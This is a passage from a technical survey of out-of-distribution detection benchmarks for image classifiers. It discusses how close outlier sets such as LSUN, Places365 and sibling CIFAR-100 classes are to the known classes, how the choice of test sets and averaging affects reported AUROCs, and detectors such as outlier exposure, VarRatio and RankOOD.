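| SVHN (house numbers) | −8.6 to −6.4 | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| Places365 (scenes) | −12.1 to −4.4 | 51.8% | 82.0% |
| Random noise | −15.1 | 53.9% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the network performs close to chance on random noise and even worse on scenes, although noise is by far the most distant set. The contrastive network's results fit CLP better, with noise the easiest set and CIFAR-10 the hardest. In other tests of the contrastive network, Winkens and colleagues got about 85% to 87% for Places365, which would not change the order.

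The poor fit makes sense because CLP comes from classifiers trained on labelled examples of the outliers. A low value means that such a classifier can tell the two sets apart, but a detector trained only on CIFAR-100 may still fail to do so. The ordinary network's trouble with random noise can't be due to closeness, since the CLP classifiers give the known classes less than a millionth of the probability on noise images.

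AUROC also depends on the detector, whereas CLP does not. For CIFAR-10 outliers, Winkens and colleagues report an AUROC of 77.1% for MSP and 63.9% for the distance-based score on their ordinary network.

CLP values from different papers may not be comparable. *Contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) gives a range of −7.74 to −4.94 for CIFAR-10 outliers with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. It calculates CLP for each known class separately, without adding up the probabilities, so these values look much more distant than those in the table. The same paper sets its boundary between near and far outliers by hand. Winkens and colleagues caution that the order of very distant sets depends on how accurate the classifiers' tiny probabilities are.

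### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, designed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to have unknown classes that differ from the known ones in meaning, without large differences in how the pictures were made. It has an easy and a hard set of unknown classes for each of four datasets.

For ImageNet, the usual 1,000 classes are the known ones, and the unknown classes come from about 10,000 others in the larger ImageNet collection. Let $d(u,c)$ be the number of steps between an unknown class $u$ and a known class $c$ in the ImageNet hierarchy. Vaze and colleagues add up the distances to all the known classes:

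$$D(u) = \sum_{c=1}^{1000} d(u,c)$$

They sort the unknown classes by this total and select 1,000 for the easy set and 1,000 for the hard one.

Adding up an unknown class's distances to the known classes can hide a very close match. Suppose there are three known classes. One unknown class is 2, 14 and 14 steps from them, for a total of 30. Another is 8 steps from each, for a total of 24. The second class has the smaller total, but the first may be much easier to confuse with a known class because it is only 2 steps from one. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the smallest distance.

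Vaze and colleagues compare classes of birds, cars and aircraft by their visual attributes. Every photograph in the bird dataset has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The researchers average the labels over each species to get 312 frequencies, then use these to measure how similar two species are. The hard set contains the unknown species that are most similar to a known one.

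The AUROCs below are for the maximum logit on a ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3% | 79.3% | 9.0 points |
| Cars | 98 | 94.0% | 82.2% | 11.8 points |
| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7% | 82.3% | 8.4 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% | 5.9 points |

The hard results for birds and aircraft include classes of medium difficulty, so the gaps would probably be larger without the medium classes. ARPL+, a second detector that learns reference points for what each class is not, has gaps of 5.3 to 11.2 points. Vaze and colleagues chose the classes by their hierarchy positions and attributes, not by detector errors, so the gaps are good evidence that unknown classes are harder to reject when they resemble known ones.

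#### Why counting classes is not enough

Openness, an older measure of difficulty, depends only on the numbers of known and unknown classes. The easy and hard ImageNet sets both have 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown classes, so their openness is identical even though AUROC differs by 5.9 points between them.

Vaze and colleagues also directly tested the effect of the number of unknown classes. When they increased it from 1,000 randomly drawn ImageNet classes to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. A small change is expected because AUROC is an average over pairs of images, and adding classes with the same mix of easy and hard images leaves that average almost unchanged.

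### Classification accuracy and rejection

How well a network rejects unknown classes also depends on how well it classifies known ones. On the small benchmarks common in open-set research, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC. Some of this correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from unknown digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects, so pooling their results would produce a correlation even if better classification didn't cause better rejection.

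Comparisons within one dataset avoid that problem. Vaze and colleagues used 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet as the known ones. They trained the same small network for longer, varied the training images more and made other standard improvements. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC from 68.9% to 83.0%. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit at the start accounted for less than a point of the AUROC gain.

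On ImageNet, the correlation across different kinds of network was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues offer an explanation based on feature size. Cross-entropy training encourages large features for images that the network classifies correctly, because they produce large logits. When the network is unsure about an image, large features can greatly increase the loss from a wrong answer, so training tends to keep them small. Images from unknown classes often have small features too, and the difference in size between known and unknown classes grows during training.

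The 14.1-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is larger than any of the four gaps between easy and hard classes. A low AUROC therefore isn't enough to show that an unknown class is close to the known ones, since the network may just need better training.

Rejection can also improve without better classification. When Lang and colleagues trained a bird network to predict genus, family and higher groups as well as species, its accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.6%, but its AUROC on the closest unknown species rose from 68.0% to 69.3%. They also trained the network to ignore the higher groups. Strengthening this training raised AUROC and lowered accuracy up to a point, beyond which both fell. These changes are much smaller than the Tiny ImageNet gain, so they don't refute the general link between accuracy and rejection.

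### Choosing the class a detector handles worst

Some researchers choose close classes from the detector's errors. Mirzae and colleagues did this in their one-class test. One detector's AUROC fell from about 99% against other CIFAR-10 classes to about 90% against the "nearest" CIFAR-100 class.

This is a reasonable stress test, because a detector's user may want to know how badly it can fail. But the test can't show that closeness causes the failure. If "nearest" means "lowest AUROC", the nearest class has the lowest AUROC by definition, whatever it looks like. For the ordinary network of Winkens and colleagues, this rule would make random noise (AUROC 53.9%) closer to CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 is (63.9%).

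Picking the worst result also makes the drop look larger than it is. Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 90% on each of 100 unknown classes, and chance variation in the test images gives the measured values a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest measured value will be around 85%. Choosing the class with one set of images and measuring AUROC on another would remove this error. Choosing the class with one detector and testing a different one would show whether the class is hard in general or only for the first detector.

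### How close LSUN is to CIFAR-100

A hierarchy gives odd results for LSUN's indoor scenes. WordNet places bedrooms under structures and beds under furniture, and the two branches meet only at "artifact", which covers nearly everything people make. Bridges are also structures, so WordNet puts a bedroom closer to a bridge than to a bed. Lang and colleagues' explanation for their plant results may apply here too, since CIFAR-100's pictures of beds and couches can include parts of the surrounding room.

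The WordNet hierarchy predicts visual similarity better for LSUN's towers and churches. It places both under "structure", along with CIFAR-100's skyscrapers, so the classes are fairly close in the hierarchy, and their pictures often look alike too.

Winkens and colleagues give no CLP for LSUN. The most similar dataset they report is Places365, which also consists of scenes. The Places365 category closest to CIFAR-100 has a CLP of −4.4, so the CIFAR-100 classes receive only about 1.2% of the probability. This is surprisingly low, because both datasets have categories for bridges, castles and skyscrapers. If the classifiers relied only on the subject of a photograph, they should divide the probability for a castle about evenly between the two castle classes, for a CLP of about −0.7. They must be using other differences between the datasets, such as how the photographs were framed or shrunk.

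A CLP for LSUN would probably have the same fault. The false detail in LSUN-resize would help a classifier recognise the images' source, so LSUN-resize could have a lower CLP than LSUN-FIX even though both show the same kinds of scene. A very low value for either version would also be weak evidence of how a detector will perform. The scenes in Places365 are mostly far from CIFAR-100 by this measure, yet the ordinary network had its lowest AUROC of the four sets on them.

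Liang and colleagues calculated the maximum mean discrepancy between LSUN and CIFAR-100, but this distance does not measure how close their classes are. Winkens and colleagues object that this kind of calculation compares pixel values directly, so it can identify only nearly identical images. It would not detect that a small, centred skyscraper and a large church tower at the edge of a picture have similar shapes.

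Attributes would measure that resemblance better. Researchers could label both datasets for features such as vertical walls, rows of windows and visible sky, then compare each LSUN category with each CIFAR-100 class. Neither dataset comes with such labels, and the bird attributes don't apply to buildings.

Ranking outlier sets by detector errors would give contradictory results for LSUN. It would be the set furthest from CIFAR-100 in the *CORE* results for MSP and energy, but closer to CIFAR-100 than Tiny ImageNet in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

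## How the choice of known and unknown classes exposes or hides failures

LSUN differs from CIFAR-100 in subject, source and image processing, so a low AUROC on it has several possible causes. Researchers can narrow them down by taking both the known and the unknown classes from the CIFAR datasets, whose images have the same size and about the same smoothness. How they divide the classes then determines which mistakes a detector can make.

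### Designs from distant scenes to sibling classes

In 2019, Yoshihashi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known classes and cropped and resized LSUN images as outliers. CIFAR-10 has no bridge or furniture classes, so this design avoids most of the overlap with LSUN that affects CIFAR-100. It can reveal when a detector accepts scenes unlike anything in its training set, but it reveals little about confusion between similar objects. A high score may also come from the flat patches in LSUN-crop or the false detail in LSUN-resize.

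CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 remove most of the differences in image format. The known classes are the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), and the unknown classes are 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 45 animal classes, so a set of 50 must also include its five classes of people or other non-animal classes. A network trained to separate four vehicle classes need not learn what animals look like, so this design can reveal whether it accepts them. However, a detector that rejects every animal may still accept an unfamiliar vehicle. Kim and colleagues mention a variant by Perera and colleagues that tests this by using CIFAR-10 vehicles as the known classes and CIFAR-100 vehicles as the unknown ones.

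A third design divides CIFAR-100 at random into 50 known and 50 unknown classes. This may sound like a mild test, but most of the unknown classes will have close relatives among the known ones. Each class has four siblings in its superclass. For an unknown class, the probability that all four are also unknown is

$$\frac{49 \cdot 48 \cdot 47 \cdot 46}{99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96} \approx 0.056$$

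On average, about three of the 50 unknown classes have no known class in their superclass. The others have one to four, so the difficulty varies between classes and between random splits. Two papers that use different splits may report different AUROCs for the same detector.

*LORD*, a paper on training open-set classifiers with examples of unknown data, holds out whole superclasses in its tests, so no unknown class shares a superclass with a known one. Such a test can reveal whether a detector accepts unfamiliar kinds of object. However, classes in different superclasses can still be similar, such as foxes and wolves or buses and streetcars, so the result depends on which superclasses the researchers hold out.

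Holding out whole superclasses could also help explain the LSUN results. If researchers held out household furniture and large man-made outdoor things, the network would never learn beds, couches or bridges. Bridge images from CIFAR-100 and LSUN would then both be true outliers with the same subject. A difference in AUROC between them would have to come from how the photographs were framed, compressed or shrunk.

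Kim and colleagues instead gave every unknown class two known siblings. A random half-and-half split also gives an unknown class about two on average (2.02), but the number varies from class to class.

| Design | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against cropped and resized LSUN | Accepting unfamiliar scenes | Confusing similar objects |
| CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 | Accepting animals as vehicles | Accepting unfamiliar vehicles |
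| Random halves of CIFAR-100 | Confusing related classes | Dependence on one lucky or unlucky split |
| Whole superclasses held out | Accepting unfamiliar kinds of object | Confusing siblings |
| Sibling classes held out | Confusing siblings | Accepting scenes, textures or noise |

### Sibling classes and LSUN-FIX on the same network

Kim and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18 networks on sibling classes and on four sets they label far: LSUN-FIX, house numbers, surface textures and random noise. The networks were trained on 40 classes. The researchers used 4,000 test images from the known classes, 6,000 from their siblings and 4,000 from LSUN-FIX.

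Besides MSP, ODIN and the deep ensemble, the table includes three methods that don't use extra outlier images in training. ReAct caps unusually large feature values. OpenMax estimates a separate probability for "unknown" from how extreme an image's features are. AugMix trains the network on blends of altered copies of each image.

The last two methods train on extra outlier images. Outlier exposure uses them from the start, while the energy method trains a finished classifier for another ten epochs to widen the gap between the energy scores of outlier and known images. The figures are AUROCs in percent, except for the accuracy on the known classes. The far average is the unweighted mean of the previous four columns.

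| Method | Accuracy | Siblings | LSUN-FIX | House numbers | Textures | Noise | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.43 | 72.16 | 70.50 | 74.91 | 70.69 | 72.10 | 72.1 |
| ODIN | 74.43 | 72.78 | 72.38 | 74.98 | 70.56 | 79.84 | 74.4 |
| ReAct | 74.44 | 72.37 | 71.67 | 76.15 | 70.69 | 55.84 | 68.6 |
| OpenMax | 74.01 | 64.15 | 71.18 | 79.93 | 79.27 | 82.99 | 78.3 |
| AugMix | 75.77 | 73.12 | 71.05 | 77.93 | 72.70 | 88.93 | 77.7 |
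| Deep ensemble | 79.45 | 75.54 | 72.57 | 81.38 | 77.47 | 94.97 | 81.6 |
| Energy, with outlier training | 68.92 | 65.56 | 86.17 | 93.86 | 93.05 | 89.94 | 90.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 72.85 | 71.07 | 86.93 | 96.12 | 97.74 | 80.93 | 90.4 |

For MSP, the LSUN-FIX scenes are slightly harder to reject than the siblings, although the benchmark labels the scenes as far. The difference is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between training runs is 1.0 point on LSUN-FIX and 0.4 on the siblings. A researcher who tested on either set alone would find MSP about equally weak.

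Outlier exposure raises AUROC by 16.4 points on LSUN-FIX but lowers it by 1.1 points on the sibling classes, so two researchers who each tested on only one of these sets would disagree about whether it helps. The average over the four far sets rises from about 72.1% to 90.4%, so a benchmark without sibling classes would make outlier exposure look like a large general improvement. Such a benchmark would hide a worse failure in the energy method, which has an equally good far average but loses 6.6 points of AUROC on the siblings.

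No method raises the sibling AUROC by more than 3.4 points. The deep ensemble gains the most and also classifies the known images best. Kim and colleagues conclude that known images and outliers are hard to rank correctly when they are close in meaning. The LSUN-FIX results complicate that conclusion because, among the methods that train without outliers, only OpenMax does better on scenes than on siblings, and it does badly on siblings.

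### Why outlier exposure might help with scenes and not with siblings

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss. For a known image $x$ of class $y$ and an auxiliary outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')$$

Here $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$, and Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, which is 2.5% with 40 classes. The network therefore learns to give one class a high probability for known images and to give all classes similar probabilities for auxiliary ones.

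Kim and colleagues removed every Tiny ImageNet class that overlapped with a CIFAR-100 class, known or unknown, and took the auxiliary images from the remaining 158. This keeps the test fair, since a detector shouldn't be trained on the classes it will have to reject. But it also means that most of the training outliers were less similar to the known classes than the siblings are, so the network could learn to reject them without learning what separates a beaver from an otter.

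Image processing may also be part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues shrank the Tiny ImageNet pictures with the same resizing operation they used for LSUN-FIX, whereas someone else had prepared the CIFAR-100 images differently. A network could reduce its training loss by learning to recognise that operation. This would help it reject LSUN-FIX images but not siblings, which come from the same source as the known images. This is an inference from how the test was built, and Kim and colleagues did not test it.

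Shared resizing doesn't seem to be the whole reason. The house-number images already come at 32 by 32 pixels, so they need no shrinking, but outlier exposure still improved AUROC on them by 21.2 points. The network may have learned a broader difference between CIFAR-100 and everything else.

A second benchmark by Kim and colleagues removes much of that difference by drawing the known, auxiliary and near-outlier images all from ImageNet. It uses 200 classes as known, 394 others for the auxiliary images and another 200 for the near outliers. With a ResNet-152, outlier exposure raised AUROC by 1.7 points on the near outliers and by an average of 1.3 points on three far sets of food, objects and places. With CIFAR-100, the average gain on far sets was 18.4 points.

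The smaller gain is what one would expect if the larger one came from recognising image sources, but it isn't proof, because the two benchmarks also differ in image size and network. A more direct test would be to shrink the auxiliary images with several methods, train a network on each version and see whether the gain on LSUN-FIX depends on whether the shrinking methods match.

### OpenOOD's near and far groups

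The CIFAR-100 benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 combines several sources of outliers instead of splitting CIFAR-100 itself. It doesn't include LSUN, so its only scene photographs come from Places365.

| Part of the benchmark | Images |
|---|---|
| Known classes | All 100 CIFAR-100 classes |
| Near-OOD | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
| Far-OOD | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 |
| Known images for tuning | 1,000 from the CIFAR-100 test set |
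| Outliers for tuning | 1,000 from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes kept out of the test |

Zhang and colleagues also require training outliers to come from different classes than test outliers. These classes overlapped in the first version of OpenOOD, which they say turned the task into ordinary classification because the network had already learned to recognise the supposedly unknown classes.

For CIFAR-10, they removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that show known classes, following the relabelling by Yang and colleagues. They say the far-OOD group is the same for CIFAR-100. If they removed only the same images there, the cleaning is incomplete, because Yang and colleagues found 2,727 Places365 images that show a CIFAR-100 class. At least 1,422 (about 4%) of the remaining 35,195 Places365 images would be mislabelled as unknown. Overlap of that size lowers the best possible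 AUROC only to about 98%, so it matters much less than the overlap in LSUN.

Zhang and colleagues expected the far sets to be easier because they differ from CIFAR images in meaning and in low-level statistics such as colour and texture. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports baseline results that can be used to check this for each outlier set. The paper's main experiment holds out whole outlier datasets from detectors that train on outliers, but the baselines don't need outliers for training. The AUROCs below are averages over three training runs, with all 100 CIFAR-100 classes known.

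| Network | MSP, CIFAR-10 (near) | MSP, Places365 (far) | Energy, CIFAR-10 (near) | Energy, Places365 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.59% | 77.72% | 79.95% | 77.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.41% | 77.50% | 78.91% | 77.44% |
| Wide ResNet | 81.72% | 78.82% | 81.74% | 78.24% |
| DenseNet | 77.97% | 75.89% | 78.49% | 75.93% |

On all four networks, both scores do slightly worse on the Places365 scenes than on CIFAR-10. They also do worse on the scenes than on Tiny ImageNet, the other near set. Places365 is labeled a far set, so the near and far labels don't match the order of difficulty for these detectors.

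A detector that uses the features can reverse the order, making Places365 easier to reject than CIFAR-10. With the ResNet-18, Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis score, reaches 77.65% on Places365 and 75.24% on CIFAR-10. With the Wide ResNet, Places365 is harder for this detector too, at 79.39% against 81.14% for CIFAR-10. Whether a scene is harder to reject than an animal or a truck therefore depends on both the score and the network.

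Some of the gap may come from overlap. Lee and Kang drew 10,000 Places365 images at random and mention no removal of known classes. Yang and colleagues found overlap in 7.5% of Places365. If overlapping images score like known ones, as in the earlier calculation for LSUN, the AUROC on the true outliers, $A$, satisfies

$$0.7772 = 0.925\,A + 0.075 \times 0.5$$

This gives about 80.0% for MSP on the ResNet-18, almost the same as the 79.59% on CIFAR-10. The same correction for the DenseNet gives 78.0%, equal to its CIFAR-10 result. Cleaning could thus make Places365 about as hard to reject as CIFAR-10, although its "far" label implies that it should be clearly easier.

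### Averages across test sets

Most papers report only one or two averages, which can hide a poor result on an important test set. Lee and Kang used the DenseNet to test a detector that measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images. It reached 91.3% on handwritten digits, 90.7% on house numbers and 91.0% on textures, but 72.7% on Places365. These four far sets average 86.4%, well above the detector's 74.0% on CIFAR-10. A reader who saw only the averages would think the detector struggles only with near outliers, but its worst result is on the scenes in Places365. Lee and Kang chose the detector's one adjustable constant using the test sets, so all these figures are somewhat too high.

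The weight a benchmark gives each test set can also change how far one detector leads another. OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark has two near sets and four far sets, so a plain average over all six gives the far group twice the weight of the near group.

| Way of averaging | MSP | Mahalanobis++ | Lead of Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sets, equal weight | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 points |
| Near and far groups, equal weight | 76.5% | 78.3% | 1.8 points |
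| Near group only | 78.1% | 75.4% | −2.7 points |

All three rows come from the same test results. MSP is the better choice here for someone who expects mostly close outliers, although Mahalanobis++ has the better overall average.

Random noise can also distort an average because results on it vary so much between training runs. In the study by Kim and colleagues, MSP's AUROC on noise had a standard deviation of 14 points over five runs, and ReAct's had a standard deviation of 23 points. The deep ensemble's average on the far datasets is 9.5 points above MSP's, and noise alone accounts for 5.7 of those points. On LSUN-FIX, the ensemble is only 2.1 points ahead.

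Kim and colleagues prefer a different metric, which also counts misclassified known images as failures. They rank all test images by the classifier's confidence and accept a growing share of them, starting from the top. Coverage is the share of images accepted, and risk is the share of accepted images that are outliers or misclassified. If the classifier accepts four images out of ten, and one of the four is an outlier while the other three are classified correctly, coverage is 40% and risk is 25%. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

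| Method | AURC × 1,000, known images only | AURC × 1,000, known images and all outliers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75 | 773 |
| Deep ensemble | 47 | 732 |
| Outlier exposure | 94 | 740 |
| Energy, with outlier training | 162 | 762 |

The first column shows that both methods trained on outliers become worse at giving low confidence to images they misclassify, which AUROC on outliers doesn't measure. The energy method is more than twice as bad as MSP. An otter misclassified as a seal is then more likely to get past the threshold.

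The second column appears to pool all the test images, which would weight each set by its size. The 10,000 noise images make up about a third of the 29,640 outliers, while the siblings make up a fifth and LSUN-FIX about an eighth. If so, a method can improve this score more by rejecting noise than by rejecting every unknown CIFAR-100 class, even though a camera is less likely to produce noise than any of the other outliers.

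### A trained class relabelled as unknown

When researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes, they may train the network on all the classes and only afterwards declare some of them unknown. The detector then has to reject images of classes the network was trained on. Tests on LSUN don't have this risk.

Balachandran found this error in July 2026 in a benchmark of scanned documents. Memos were the unknown class, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data for known documents came from the same training set. The detector measures how an image's features change when parts of the network are switched off, then calculates a Mahalanobis distance from those changes. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training documents and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. The original network had not trained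 on advertisements, and with those as the unknown class, the AUROC was 0.936.

A weak detector should score about 50%, so a score this far below chance is a useful warning. The detector correctly ranked memos as familiar, often more familiar than new documents from the other classes, and the benchmark counted each of those rankings as an error.

#### How the test for leaks works

Balachandran turned the episode into a test that requires no retraining of the network. It uses the features of the known images and of the suspect class, and has two conditions:

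- A linear classifier that sees labels for both groups separates them with an AUROC of at least 95%.
- The better of two detectors that see only known training images, the Mahalanobis score and the distance to nearby training images, has an AUROC below 65%.

A network trained on a class usually learns features specific to that class, so a classifier trained with labels can easily pick it out. But if the class is also part of the detector's reference data, its images don't look unusual. A new class that is hard to detect should often be hard to separate with labels too, since the network never learned to distinguish it.

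To check the test, Balachandran deliberately leaked classes in experiments with ResNet-50 networks and vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each leak had a matched control that used the same network and class but removed that class from the detector's reference data. The table gives four of the 20 leak-control pairs. For CIFAR-100, each suspect group contains five classes.

| Known dataset and network | Suspect classes | Classifier with labels | Best detector, leaked | Best detector, control |
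|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Third group | 96.3% | 55.5% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Fifth group | 98.7% | 39.2% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | Third group | 98.3% | 64.5% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Cat | 99.3% | 77.5% | 99.2% |

The test caught 18 of the 20 leaks. Both misses were cats in CIFAR-10, one on each type of network. Balachandran attributes the misses to cats lying at the edge of the known features, which makes them look fairly unusual even when they are in the reference data. The test flagged none of the 20 controls.

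The control figures shouldn't be read as results on unknown classes, because removing a class from the reference data doesn't remove the features the network learned for it. A network that had never been trained on the class might give it features much closer to those of its sibling classes. In the sibling test by Kim and colleagues, where the networks hadn't been trained on the unknown classes, no method scored above 75.5%.

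#### Why CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 set it off

Balachandran also ran the test on 24 ordinary dataset pairs in which no leak was possible. It gave one false positive, for a ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The classifier with labels reached 95.3%, just above its limit, and the best detector reached 63.5%, just below its limit. With the vision transformer, the best detector reached 91.9% on the same pair, and the test did not flag it.

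Balachandran attributes the false alarm to CIFAR-100's detailed classes covering the broad categories of CIFAR-10. Most of them don't strictly do so, since CIFAR-100 has no cat, dog, horse or ship class. But it does have tigers, wolves, cattle and pickup trucks, and a ResNet-50 may give a dog much the same features as a wolf. CIFAR-10 images would then lie among the known ones even though the model wasn't trained on any of their classes.

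A clean outlier set can meet both conditions. For example, suppose the features vary independently in 100 directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the outliers differ from the known images only by a shift of 3 in one direction. A classifier trained with labels can learn that direction and reach an AUROC of about 98%. The Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations in all 100 directions, so the shift raises the average total only from 100 to 109, while the totals have a standard deviation of about 14. The resulting AUROC is about 67%. A slightly smaller shift would bring the Mahalanobis AUROC below 65% and still leave the classifier's above 95%.

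A third measurement, the AUROC of MSP, might distinguish the two cases. It should be near 50% for a leaked class, because a network should be about as confident about that class as about its other classes. In Lee and Kang's table, it was 78% to 82% for the four CIFAR-100 networks with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. This would need checking, because Balachandran didn't use MSP in the test and Lee and Kang's networks had a different training history. For splits of a single dataset, the matched control is a more established check, in which researchers remove the suspect class from the reference data and see whether the score recovers.

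The test also fails to detect the kind of mislabelling found in LSUN. One of the 24 pairs has CIFAR-10 as the known classes and STL-10 as the outliers, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. If the STL-10 classes are equally large, 90% of these outliers show known classes, and a perfect detector that judged only content would have an AUROC of about 55%. The best detector on the ResNet-50 reached 80.3%, so it must have been rejecting many ordinary cars and cats because they came from another dataset. That score was too high for the test to flag the pair. LSUN's bridges are mislabelled in the same way, and a detector that recognises LSUN by its image processing would also score too high for the test to reveal the problem.

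## Which detectors improve on close outliers, and whether the gain carries over to new test sets

Recent detectors have improved more on distant outliers than on close ones. The size of the gain depends largely on whether a detector uses only an already trained CIFAR-100 classifier, changes the classifier's training, adds outlier images or starts from a much larger model.

The table gives average AUROCs on the near and far sets of OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 benchmark. The figures for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 come from *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025). Those for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, come from *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

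| What the detector uses | Detector | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished classifier | MSP | 80.27% | 77.76% |
| A finished classifier | GEN | 81.31% | 79.68% |
| A finished classifier | Relative Mahalanobis | 80.15% | 82.92% |
| Changed training, no outlier images | RankOOD | 80.67% | 83.63% |
| Changed training, no outlier images | G-ODIN | 77.15% | 85.67% |
| Training with outlier images | Outlier exposure | 88.30% | 81.41% |
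| CLIP and the known class names | MCM | 71.00% | 76.00% |
| CLIP, class names and other words | NegLabel | 70.58% | 89.68% |
| CLIP, words and unlabelled test images | InterNeg | 85.45% | 96.39% |
| CLIP, words and unlabelled test images | TINS | 88.36% | 99.05% |

GEN measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and G-ODIN is a version of ODIN that needs no outliers for tuning. Among the ResNet-18 detectors that train without outlier images, the largest gain over MSP is 7.9 points on the far sets but only 1.0 point on the near sets. Outlier exposure does much better on the near sets, although it slightly lowered AUROC on sibling classes in the test by Kim and colleagues.

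Only the AUROCs are safe to compare across these papers. Denipitiyage and colleagues report a near-OOD FPR95 of 54.80% for MSP, while Lee and Kang report 78.93%, even though their AUROCs differ by only about two points. The two papers probably count different images as errors.

### Scores from a finished classifier

Lee and Kang ran eleven post-hoc detectors on six kinds of CIFAR-100 network. GEN did best on the near sets, with 78.94% compared with 78.06% for MSP. Even this small lead came from a comparison that favored GEN, because they chose its one adjustable constant using the test sets.

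Their own score, VarRatio, had the best far result, 82.84% compared with 74.95% for MSP, but was 1.5 points worse than MSP on the near sets. It has no constant to tune and uses the same squared distances to the class averages, $D_c(x)$, as Mahalanobis++. With the sign turned so that known images score higher, the score is

$$S_{\text{VR}}(x) = \log \operatorname{Var}_c D_c(x) - \log \min_c D_c(x)$$

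A typical known image is close to one class average and far from the rest, so its smallest distance is low and its distances vary a lot. An image unlike any class tends to be about equally far from all the averages. The distances below are invented and assume a network with four classes.

| Image | Distances to the four averages | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscraper (known) | 4, 36, 40, 40 | 228 | 4.04 |
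| Church tower (outlier) | 8, 34, 38, 40 | 166 | 3.03 |
| Rough wall (outlier) | 24, 30, 32, 34 | 14 | −0.54 |

The wall is easy to reject. The tower has almost the same pattern of distances as the skyscraper. Many real skyscrapers will be less typical than this one, so a threshold that accepts most of them will probably accept the tower too.

VarRatio needs no constant because rescaling the distances doesn't change how it ranks images. Doubling every distance quadruples the variance and doubles the smallest distance, which adds the same amount to every image's score. Other detectors combine the same two quantities by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the smallest distance, and the best multiple changes with the scale of the features.

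### Changing how the classifier trains

RankOOD uses the order of all the class scores, while MSP depends mainly on how far the top score exceeds the others. An ordinary classifier shown a picture of a wolf often ranks "fox" high and "bus" low. Denipitiyage and colleagues turn this tendency into a rule in three steps.

1. They take a trained classifier and, for each class, count how often every other class appears in each position when the classifier gets a training image right. From these counts, they choose one fixed order per class.
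2. They train a new classifier to give the correct class the top score and also to put the other classes in that order. For CIFAR-100, they use only the ten highest and ten lowest positions.
3. For a test image, they look up the order belonging to the predicted class. The detection score falls when classes are out of place or their logits differ from those of typical training images.

The training loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. If $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{K-1}$ is the expected order of $K$ classes and $z_{\pi_i}$ the logit of the class in position $i$, the probability of the order is

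$$P(\pi) = \prod_{i=0}^{K-1} \frac{e^{z_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K-1} e^{z_{\pi_j}}}$$

Suppose the expected order is wolf, fox, bus. If an image has logits of 3, 2 and 0 for these classes, the probability of that order is 0.705 × 0.881, or about 0.62. If the logits are 3, 0 and 2, the probability is 0.705 × 0.119, or about 0.08. The MSP is 0.705 in both cases, so it does not reflect the difference in order.

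RankOOD helps more with distant outliers than with close ones. Its AUROC is 5.9 points above MSP's on far outliers but only 0.4 points above on near ones, where GEN does better without retraining. One likely reason is that the network gives a close outlier a convincing top class and also ranks the other classes as it would for a real member of that class. If it mistakes a dog for a wolf, it will probably rank fox above bus, as it would for a real wolf.

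Denipitiyage and colleagues emphasise FPR95, on which they report a 3.36% relative improvement over GEN for the near sets. The rate falls from 54.42% to 52.59%, or 1.8 percentage points. RankOOD's network trains only on known images, but the method learns how much weight to give each position from validation data that include outliers.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, make artificial outliers out of known images. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training, when the features of each class gather tightly around their average and the averages end up about equally far from a common centre. They pick two images of different classes and mix their features:

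$$h_{\text{mix}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j$$

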